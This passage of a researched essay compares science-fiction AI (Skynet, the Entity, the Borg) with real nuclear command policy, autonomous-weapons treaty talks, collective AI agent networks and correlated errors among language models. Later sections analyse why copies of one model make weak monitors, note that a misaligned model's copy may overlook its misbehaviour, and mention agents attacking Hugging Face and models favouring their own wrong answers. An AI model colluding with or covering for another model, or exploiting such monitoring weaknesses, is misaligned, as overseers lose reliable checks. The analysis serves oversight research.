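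None of this changed who could launch a missile. The released text of NSDD-145 never mentions nuclear weapons. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one model for the film's hero, told MEL Magazine that the film led to "more humans" in the loop, but offered no evidence. Weinberg flatly denies that films changed Reagan's nuclear policy. Reagan's horror of nuclear war predated the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* ranks him among the most nuclear-averse presidents of the Cold War and describes the briefings on war plans he received in 1982.

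### Biden and the Entity

Journalists told a similar story about Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported that day, in the Associated Press article *Biden signing new AI order*, that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one evening at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned, he "saw plenty more to worry about". Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order.

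Reed is the only witness, and *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that he also led the work on the order. Few people knew better what had gone into it, but he also had a reason to want attention for it. Reed never said that the film caused anything, and he took for granted in his remark that Biden was already worried. The dates support this, since Biden discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June and the film opened in July. Biden's science advisers took up AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more.

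Every part of the order can be explained without the film. Boak and O'Brien trace its provisions on labelling AI-made content to things Biden had seen and heard, including fake pictures of himself and his dog and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The Entity also imitates a friend's voice in the film, which may have reinforced the point. The order's other main provisions required leading developers to share safety test results with the government and directed a federal agency to write testing standards.

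Agencies spent 2024 carrying out Biden's executive order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) records that Reed gathered senior officials that January to review their progress. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed one meant to remove barriers to American AI development. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had founded alongside the original order, continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

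### A system that waits for silence

Neither president's document addressed the removal of human decisions from nuclear launch, the one feature of Skynet that belongs to nuclear policy. Lawrence Lasker, one of the *WarGames* screenwriters, told MEL Magazine that General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD, complained to him over a drink that the Defense Department kept trying to take humans out of the loop to save time. Hartinger had seen false alarms, and said he slept well because he was in charge.

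The Soviet Union came closest to handing control of nuclear launch to a machine. Its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", became known in the West in the 1990s through the American analyst Bruce Blair. The journalist David Hoffman later described it in detail, with help from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. The leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor for the light, radiation and shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and other equipment would check whether the high command was still in contact. If there had been explosions and contact was lost, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles below. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it. They ran a full test in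 November 1984, within weeks of *The Terminator*'s release, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service. Outsiders cannot verify how much of it is automatic today.

Perimeter shares very little with Skynet. It did not learn, had no goal that a shutdown would frustrate, and was meant to act only after an attack had landed. Yarynich argued that it made war less likely. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them before they can respond have a reason to fire on the first warning. If they know that retaliation will follow anyway, they can wait to see whether the warning is true. This is a serious argument for partial automation, though it depends on the sensors working during a crisis. Secrecy also made the system much less useful, because it could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it.

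American policy goes further than Perimeter in keeping people involved. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024, Congress wrote into law a policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out such a decision. A month earlier, on 16 November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time China had joined the United States in doing so.

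The Lima statement is narrower than the American promise. It covers a leader's decision but not the information behind it, and it has no means of verification. There has been little progress since. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. In February 2026 New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired. Its inspectors counted missiles and warheads but never examined launch software, so a promise about human control would have been hard to check even under the treaty.

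### Believing the screen

A leader could keep all of these promises and still start a war by mistake. The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously* describes how NORAD's computers reported a Soviet attack in June 1980 because of a faulty 46-cent part. Seven months earlier, someone had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system, which is close to what happens in *WarGames*.

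The best-known case came in September 1983, less than four months after WarGames opened. It was a tense month, in which Soviet forces had already shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to decide whether to believe the warning. He judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, noticed that ground radar showed nothing, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warning. WGBH likens the crisis to the film's plot, but it involved no intruder or scheming computer.

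A hypothetical example shows why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose a surprise attack has a one-in-a-million chance of coming on any given day, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would give about 100 false alarms and one true one, so any single alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real. If a second system, equally accurate and failing independently, raises an alarm on the same day, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 99%.

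The value of an AI adviser therefore depends on its independence from the first system. An adviser that reads the same satellite data and agrees adds almost nothing, yet to a president it may feel like a second opinion. People also tend to defer to machines that are usually right, a habit known as automation bias. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American. Investigators found that the Patriot's operators had learned to trust its software, and the crew that hit the British jet had about a minute to act.

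Nuclear commanders want AI for this kind of work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI should help people decide faster but must never decide for them. Speed helps if it gives a president more time to think, but it hurts if planners use the time saved to demand an earlier answer. The quality of the advice also matters. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. Because the models were playing leaders rather than advising them, the figure shows little about what they would recommend in a real crisis, but it is still a reason to test such systems before anyone consults them in one.

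Films seldom dwell on this danger because a false alarm has no villain and the right response is usually to do nothing, which makes poor drama. *WarGames* is a partial exception. Near the end, the computer's designer persuades the general at NORAD that the missiles on his screens are not real, and the general waits. A few minutes later, though, the computer is searching for the launch codes, and the film has a villain again. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity seizes the world's nuclear arsenals one after another and threatens to control them all. In reality, nine states have nuclear arsenals, and several have their own warning systems, any of which can be wrong. Even without a hostile machine, one state's response to a false alarm may look to another like preparation for an attack.

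## The campaign to stop "killer robots"

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Since April 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of humanitarian groups, has asked governments for a treaty against such weapons. Critics accuse it of exploiting fears that come from the *Terminator* films. Its defenders reply that officials themselves bring up the films to make a real concern look childish. The political scientist Charli Carpenter has studied both charges, first among the campaigners and later, with Kevin Young, among the American public.

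### Where the name came from

In *The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter traces the campaign to a network of scientists and philosophers, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who co-founded it, objected that the laws of war require soldiers to tell combatants from civilians, and he could see no way for an autonomous robot to do that. Disarmament groups turned down the network's request for help. Reporters had been using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* references in their coverage since at least 2007, and the groups feared that people would dismiss the subject as science fiction.

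When campaigners took up the cause, they adopted the label "killer robots", which had previously put them off. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained that science fiction becomes "the elephant in the room" if nobody mentions it, so it is better to mention it once and move on to real weapons. The campaign stated in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. Its mascot was a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham. The campaign used "killer robots" in its press releases, but "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control" in its papers for diplomats.

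Picture editors took little notice. When the United Nations held an expert meeting on the weapons in May 2014, Reuters ran an image from *The Terminator*, and the *Wall Street Journal* used the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots". Opinion writers told Carpenter they were dismayed by the pictures that appeared above their pieces. Such images still appear. A site about international justice used a stock image of a robot army to illustrate *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026), a long article previewing last month's treaty talks. But NPR ran *Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026), which covered the same talks, under a photograph of a Ukrainian attack drone, which is much closer to what the diplomats were discussing.

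### Who brings up Skynet

Greg McNeal of *Forbes* accused the campaign of scare tactics as early as 2013. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, made the fullest official version of the charge in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons* (2020), where he wrote that activists had built their message around "evocative 'Skynet' imagery" to cut debate short. Ford names Skynet repeatedly, but the passages he quotes from the campaign are about compassion, judgement and accountability, and none of them refers to a film.

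Carpenter had noticed the same pattern in Geneva in 2014. She reports that no campaigner invoked the films on the conference floor, and that the speakers who did were defenders of the weapons. One expert opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" instead of demonising the technology. Carpenter is not neutral, since her articles defend the campaign, and a group with "killer robots" in its name can hardly disown the image altogether. Still, this evidence supports the second charge better than the first.

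Ford's other arguments don't depend on Skynet. He points out that some weapons have attacked without a further human decision for decades, including mines that detect the clank of tank treads and a naval gun that sailors can set to shoot down incoming missiles by itself. He thinks the setting matters more than the degree of autonomy, since a tank battle in an empty desert puts few civilians at risk. He thinks testing should settle whether machines are worse than soldiers at recognising civilians. He also doubts that anyone could verify a ban, because a drone with a radio link may or may not have a person in charge of it, and an inspector could find out only by understanding its software.

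A treaty could meet the first of these objections by allowing guns that shoot at missiles and forbidding weapons that choose people as targets. The objection about verification is harder to meet, as it is for promises about nuclear launch. But Sharkey's objection doesn't depend on Skynet either. By opening with Hollywood, Ford encourages his readers to see one side as emotional before they have compared the arguments.

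### The "Terminator conundrum"

A senior Pentagon officer also invoked the film. In January 2016 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told an audience at the Brookings Institution that the United States could already build autonomous versions of every kind of vehicle it then operated by remote control in the air, at sea or on land. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he said this raised the question of whether Americans were willing to let such machines attack an enemy. He called the ethical and legal difficulties the "Terminator conundrum", and asked how anyone would know what was in the vehicle's mind. In a longer extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said he would let a weapon learn a target's signature and identify the target, but a human had to decide to attack.

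That August he raised a different problem. In remarks reported in the Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’*, he said that law might restrain people from building such weapons, but "there will be violators". So the phrase came to cover both the danger that machines might rebel and the danger that enemies might build such weapons. Only the first has much to do with Skynet. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, was worried about the second when he asked how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators", meaning rival states using machines that make decisions faster, even if they make bad ones.

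The press then made the conundrum sound more like the film. In August 2016 Selva estimated that the capability was about ten years away. The *Examiner* took him to mean weapons that decide without human intervention whether to inflict harm. But in Mulrine Grobe's *Pentagon is worrying about 'Terminator' coming true. Seriously* (2016), the estimate follows a sentence about a military network that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity, so a reader could easily conclude that a general expected Skynet by 2026. Even the Pentagon's own news service began its report by suggesting that the idea behind the films might not be "so far-fetched" (Garamone, 2016). C4ISRNET reported that Selva tried to separate the military's aims from the films at a later event. He said the military wanted narrow AI, which performs a specific task, and had no interest in general AI, which he compared to the T-1000, the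 shape-shifting killer in *Terminator 2*.

Reynolds (2023), in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, argues that such talk affects how officials think. Films supply them with "rhetorical repertoires", ready-made ways of explaining what is at stake. One danger is that attention goes to future superintelligent machines instead of software already in use. His examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to process and analyse military data with AI, and Palantir's software, which the company says informs targeting decisions in Ukraine. The other danger is an arms race, because building weapons faster looks like the way to be safe if "they" may soon have Terminators.

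Reynolds shows convincingly that officials talk this way, but he doesn't identify a weapon or a budget that would have been different without the films. Work had reason to worry about Chinese and Russian weapons regardless of the films. As with Reagan and Biden, the film clearly came up in conversation, but its effect on decisions is much harder to establish.

### What fiction did for the campaigners

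For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates in depth and observed key campaign events. She found that science fiction had not caused the campaign but did make conversation easier between people who disagreed. In a blog post from the same project, *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she describes popular culture as a "lubricant" because a silly reference eases an ugly argument and lets campaigners and their opponents laugh together as fellow nerds before they resume debating the rules for killing. She also found that most of the science-fiction framing came from the media and independent bloggers.

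Interviews are weak evidence of whether films influenced the campaign, because advocates would rather say that the laws of war motivated them than that a film did. The disarmament groups' actions are better evidence. They refused the cause at first because it sounded like Hollywood, so if films affected the campaign's timing, they probably delayed it.

### The survey experiment

Carpenter first tested whether the label "killer robots" frightens the public in 2013, with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans that she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about robotic weapons and the other half about "lethal robots". She also asked about either a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" or the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most respondents opposed the weapons either way, nearly 40% of them strongly.

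Young and Carpenter published a fuller experiment in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018. They again surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied the label. They also gave people a list of popular films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards.

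The label had no significant effect, even after the researchers adjusted for other influences on opinion. The order of the questions also had no significant effect across the whole sample. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and asking the film questions first increased opposition among the most devoted fans only. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or practical reasons.

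The sample size and design match Carpenter's 2013 survey so closely that the paper is probably a further analysis of the same answers, in which case it doesn't count as an independent repeat. The null results also have limited precision. If about 40% of people are strongly opposed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 500 is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06,

or roughly six percentage points. The label could therefore shift opinion by a few points without the survey detecting it. It could not plausibly account for a majority.

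The result for heavy viewers does not show that watching science fiction makes people oppose the weapons. Young and Carpenter decided who saw which label and who got the film questions first, so apart from chance, only the label or the order could explain a difference between those groups. But they had no control over how much science fiction people had watched over the years. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films that match their views, or something else, such as an interest in technology, may lead people both to watch the films and to worry about the weapons. To show that viewing causes opposition, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch the films or something else, and then compare their views.

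The extra opposition among fans who got the film questions first is better evidence of a causal effect, because the researchers controlled the order of the questions. But those fans are a small part of a sample of 1,000, so the estimate is uncertain. Reminding someone of a film is also different from showing it to them for the first time.

Other factors do change public opinion on these weapons. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reported on Duck of Minerva (2016) that support rises when people hear that the weapons are necessary. Officials who warn that rivals will build them may therefore influence the public more than campaigners who call them robots.

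The military analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018), wonders how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. A survey like Young and Carpenter's cannot answer this, because nearly everyone in both halves of the sample had presumably known about the Terminator for years.

### Drones and targeting software

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines that already use AI, along with software that helps commanders choose targets. None of these resembles the humanoid robot Arnold Schwarzenegger played in *The Terminator*. NPR reported in November 2026 that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. According to the UN, drones of all kinds have caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year.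 People remain in control for now, though often from very far away.

Campaigners say that armies have already tested or used killer robots in Ukraine and Gaza. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. Suppose a pilot picks out a truck, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone's software completes the attack. Nobody can call off the strike if children climb into the truck after the link is lost. With targeting software, a person makes the final decision, but perhaps in a few seconds and without time to check the software's recommendation. People who picture killer robots as Terminators would probably not object to either system.

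The film is right that people may give machines the authority to kill, but it is misleading about who would own them. Skynet controls all the robots in the film, but Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups and individuals. Destroying one laboratory would not stop such weapons, so controlling them requires rules that many owners will follow.

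### The treaty talks and the new command

Governments have so far failed to agree on such rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. Before the November 2026 review conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year. The UN secretary-general and the pope supported the request. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

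In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) recounts how Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. European diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. At 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument on the weapons, though it may not be binding, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. Brazil, Ireland and other supporters of a treaty made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

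Campaigners could still seek a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Landmine campaigners gave up on that convention in the 1990s, and sympathetic governments negotiated a ban outside it in 1997. China, Russia and the United States never joined the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might stigmatize the weapons, but it would leave out several of the countries best able to build them.

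American policy is meanwhile moving towards wider military use of AI. In June 2026 Donald Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He drew a comparison with the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbows defeated a larger French army. That comparison suits these weapons better than the Terminator does, because drones, like longbows, matter mainly when they are cheap and plentiful.

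The Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation from Congress. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo under which Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. Under the memo, the command would begin operating on 1 October 2027, at least three months before the experts in Geneva are due to report.

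## The Borg as a model for networks of AI agents

In March 2024, *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, by the computer scientists Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, proposed a kind of AI that resembles the Borg more than Skynet. This "collective AI" would consist of many separate units that each keep learning throughout their working lives and share what they learn. Andrea Soltoggio of Loughborough University in England led the work, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. The paper reviewed some early experiments but did not describe a working system.

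### How collective AI would work

Developers normally train a model and then freeze its weights. Further training on new tasks tends to erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in "lifelong learning" look for ways to avoid this. Collective AI depends on lifelong learning because a unit that forgets has little to pass on. Soltoggio and colleagues list four abilities that each unit needs: combining what it learns from its own sensors with what it gets from others, reusing old knowledge to learn new tasks faster, requesting and sending particular pieces of knowledge, and organising all this without a central authority.

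A unit could send raw data, which works with almost any kind of model but takes up bandwidth and may expose private information. It could instead send weights, which are more compact because training has already extracted the useful information from the data, but usually only a model of the same design can use them. Units with a common language could also exchange symbols or descriptions of tasks. They might broadcast each discovery, which could flood a large network with repeats, or share it only on request, in which case some units will miss discoveries they had no reason to request.

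A network of AI agents is appealing because the agents can learn from one another. In computer security, for example, one agent can work out a defence against a new kind of attack and send it to the rest, protecting them before they encounter it. The Borg's shields adapt in much the same way. Rovers and orbiters on Mars, where a signal to Earth and back takes between 6 and 40 minutes, could share what they learn without waiting for engineers.

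### Why people mentioned the Borg

Soltoggio and colleagues mentioned the Borg only once, in a passage about risks. They worried that a unit could acquire a harmful skill and spread it before any human intervened, and that shutting down some units might not get rid of it. They cited the Borg as an example of how science fiction has expressed such fears.

The publicity made the fiction more prominent. Loughborough University announced in a headline that the future of AI "is similar to that of Star Trek". TNW followed with *Scientists think ‘collective AI’ will resemble Star Trek’s Borg* (2024), adding "only nicer (hopefully)" in the headline. The Jersey Evening Post also mentioned the Replicators, the machine villains of *Stargate SG-1*.

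The researchers say that, unlike in the Borg, each unit keeps its own goals and answers to no central authority. Soltoggio told TNW that units can also join or leave at any time, so membership is voluntary in at least that sense. He called the result "a democracy of AI agents" and expected it to reduce the risk that a few large systems dominate, which is in effect an argument for a multipolar outcome.

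The independence of the units' goals addresses the fear of a single mind with a single purpose. It does much less about the danger that made the researchers think of the Borg, because a harmful skill can spread among units that have nothing else in common. A unit with its own goals may even have its own use for the skill. Soltoggio and colleagues partly concede this when they note that, without central governance, it may be unclear who is responsible for what a unit does with borrowed knowledge. Their proposal that units test new knowledge before using it seems more useful against this danger than independent goals.

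### What researchers have built since

Soltoggio's group has since built a small version. Nath, Peridis and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*, gave each of 28 agents a different navigation task, some much harder than others. Each agent sends the others a numerical summary of its task and borrows only from those doing better at a similar task. Agents working alone failed 18 of the 28 tasks on average, while agents that shared failed two. No central program controlled what they shared, and agents with easy tasks ended up helping those with harder ones.

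These were simple test environments, and the method only works if the agents have the same underlying neural network. This is because an agent borrows a "mask", a pattern that selects which parts of the network to use. All 28 agents therefore started with an identical frozen network. They had separate tasks and no ruler, but they were much less independent of one another than the word "democracy" suggests.

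*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) avoided that restriction by having agents share text and programs. Three agents explored separate worlds in the video game Minecraft for 30 game days. Each kept a private record of its experiences and put general lessons into a common store, along with short programs for tasks it had mastered. The models' weights never changed. Groups running on four different language models all obtained obsidian, a material that players reach fairly late, while agents with no lasting memory did worse. That comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing, because those agents couldn't keep their own lessons either. But the researchers also gave one group's store to a new group running a different model, and the new group survived better and got further.

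Some AI networks still rely on central machinery. In *OpenKAGE*, a single program merges the agents' lessons every two game days. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, most systems that learn on phones and other small devices still send their updates to a central server, which a project called CollEdge aims to change. Loughborough University reported that Soltoggio expected large models to die out, but the Minecraft agents still run on them.

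### Testing the Borg's features

Shared memory is the Borg feature that is easiest to find in real systems, though engineers have to build it. The Minecraft agents share some of their memories but keep others private, which no drone can do.

Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents, is evidence against the idea that a hive mind forms once enough agents are talking to one another. It had more than two million members by February 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for signs that they were growing alike. The average content of the site stabilized quickly, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents barely adjusted to feedback or to those they talked with, no lasting leaders emerged, and the members had no shared memory of who had been influential. However, the site was young, and agents with better memories might influence one another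 more.

Connecting AI agents therefore doesn't make them think alike, or at least it didn't on Moltbook. Li and colleagues suspect that what an agent posts over time depends mostly on its underlying model or initial instructions.

Whether agents share a goal depends largely on the people who set them up. Yuan and colleagues gave their three agents different personas and let each choose its own goal every morning. An operator could just as easily give a million agents the same goal, which they could pursue without a hive mind.

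### Three ways to act alike

When many agents do the same thing, a central program may be directing them, they may be exchanging messages, or they may be copies with the same weights. The Borg analogy covers the first two cases, since the queen gives orders and the drones share thoughts. It makes the third easy to overlook, in which agents can act alike without communicating.

Central direction can help a network of agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents across 260 configurations. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nothing checked their results, but only by a factor of 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that was easy to divide up, but every kind of team did worse than a single agent on tasks that required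 planning in sequence. Agents can also work together through messages without a coordinator, as those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, came across something closer to the third possibility. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, he describes setting 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The copies had no coordinator. They shared a store of code and claimed jobs by leaving a text file there, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious. This worked while there were hundreds of separate faults to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

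The task was partly responsible. When a kernel fails to build, every agent faces the same first obstacle, so 16 different models might have got stuck too. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, is a better test of what shared weights do. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, in fresh sessions and without being told the source. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's errors were. Neither messages between copies nor loyalty could explain this, because the judge could not tell which answers were its own.

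An operator can switch off a faulty central program or block harmful messages between agents, but if the copies share a fault, the developer has to correct the weights and replace every copy.

### What happens when copies check one another

Companies often use one AI system to check another's work, and it is convenient to use a copy of the same model. An illustration with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose *n* agents inspect the same piece of work and each fails to notice a certain fault with probability *p*. With probability *c* they all share one outcome, so either all of them notice the fault or none does. Otherwise they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them fail is

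*cp* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ*.

For ten agents that each fail 1% of the time, this gives:

| Chance of a shared outcome (*c*) | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.3 | about 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

Each agent is equally reliable in all three rows, but how much the other nine add depends on *c*. When *c* is 1, they add nothing. When *c* is 0.3, a second agent cuts the chance of a complete failure from 0.01 to 0.00307, and the remaining eight only reduce it to 0.003. Even when *c* is 0.001, the chance is about 10⁻⁵, far higher than 10⁻²⁰.

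For copies of one model, *c* is usually below 1, because models choose their words partly at random and the copies may have different instructions. But if a fault comes from the weights, ten approvals may be little more reliable than one. Similarly, a president's AI adviser adds little if it reads the same satellite data as the warning system. Misalignment can be shared too. If training has left a model inclined to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour, a copy monitoring it will probably overlook that misbehaviour as well.

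### How different are different models?

Models from different companies also make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third that random guessing would produce. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. If that trend continues, models will become less useful for catching one another's remaining mistakes as they improve.

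More votes don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *φ* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, which is respectable but far from the near certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

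Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people, and some of the items were ambiguous, so part of the shared "error" may be reasonable disagreement. But the corresponding figure for human judges on the same items was 5.8 independent votes, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the questions have a legal answer, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority didn't always choose it.

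Average correlation can also make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause that affects every model at once, which is what *c* represents in the illustration. However, the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that flawed questions may also cause shared errors. If the official answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail.

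Researchers disagree somewhat about how much it helps to pick a checker from another model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to accept wrong solutions when they check their own work or that of closely related models, and that dissimilar checkers are more reliable. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a much smaller benefit. They applied simple classifiers to the internal activity of 15 models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

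Two models that are often wrong will sometimes be wrong together by coincidence. In these tests, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a more accurate checker could help more than one less similar to the model it checks. The two results may also differ because Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims, while in the earlier study one model judged another's solutions, which gives the judging model more opportunity to be misled by reasoning like its own.

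*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI models catch errors planted in code and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material caught 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so this experiment also leaves open whether the outside model helped because it was different or because it was better at finding errors. Song also could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

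A copy can still be a useful checker if it has new evidence to work from. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a copy given finished work can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts that disagree, look up a source or redo a calculation. It may then find evidence that the original never looked for, even though it has the same weights. This works less well when the copy has to decide for itself what counts as correct. In 28.5% of the failed self-checks that *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined in engineering software, the program and the test shared an unchecked assumption or error. In one case, the model Kimi K3 misread a property of a material and used the misreading in both its program and the results it expected.

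Carlini got his 16 copies of Claude moving again by using GCC, an established compiler, as an outside standard. He compiled most of the Linux kernel with GCC and left each copy a different random selection of files. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in that copy's files, so the copies could work on different bugs. A seventeenth Claude would have been a less useful standard, because it would probably have made many of the same mistakes as the other 16. GCC's developers had written it without Claude, so its faults were unlikely to match Claude's.

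## The Borg as a picture of people who think alike

Writers have also used the Borg to picture what may happen to people, comparing the Collective with totalitarian states, corporations, and crowds permanently connected by their devices. The danger in these comparisons is that people lose the ability to think for themselves or refuse, whether or not any machine tries to take power.

### States, companies and phones

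The Prindle Institute's *The Totalitarianism of the Borg* borrows two accounts of total control from the philosopher Alan Haworth. In the first, rulers shrink the space in which people can act on their own, and in the second, they control what people want. Haworth thinks no state can fully achieve the first, because its rulers would have to direct every action and thought. The Borg achieve both, since their drones cannot disobey and do not want to.

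Real dictatorships fall well short of the Borg's uniformity. Their subjects can obey in public and disagree at home, and the rulers need police and informers because they cannot read minds. Unlike a dictatorship, the Borg of the early episodes have no ruler who profits from the drones' obedience.

Steven Coulter (2016), in *Resistance is Futile*, applies the image to corporations. He compares a company to an ant colony, the kind of "superorganism" on which he says the Borg were modelled. He thinks people misjudge a company when they treat it as a person with a conscience or as a machine that only follows instructions. A company's plan lies in legal documents rather than in anyone's head, and the company divides labour, outlives its members and replaces those who won't go along. Better managers would therefore change little. Coulter's main worry is climate change, because companies that need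 constant growth will keep burning fossil fuels.

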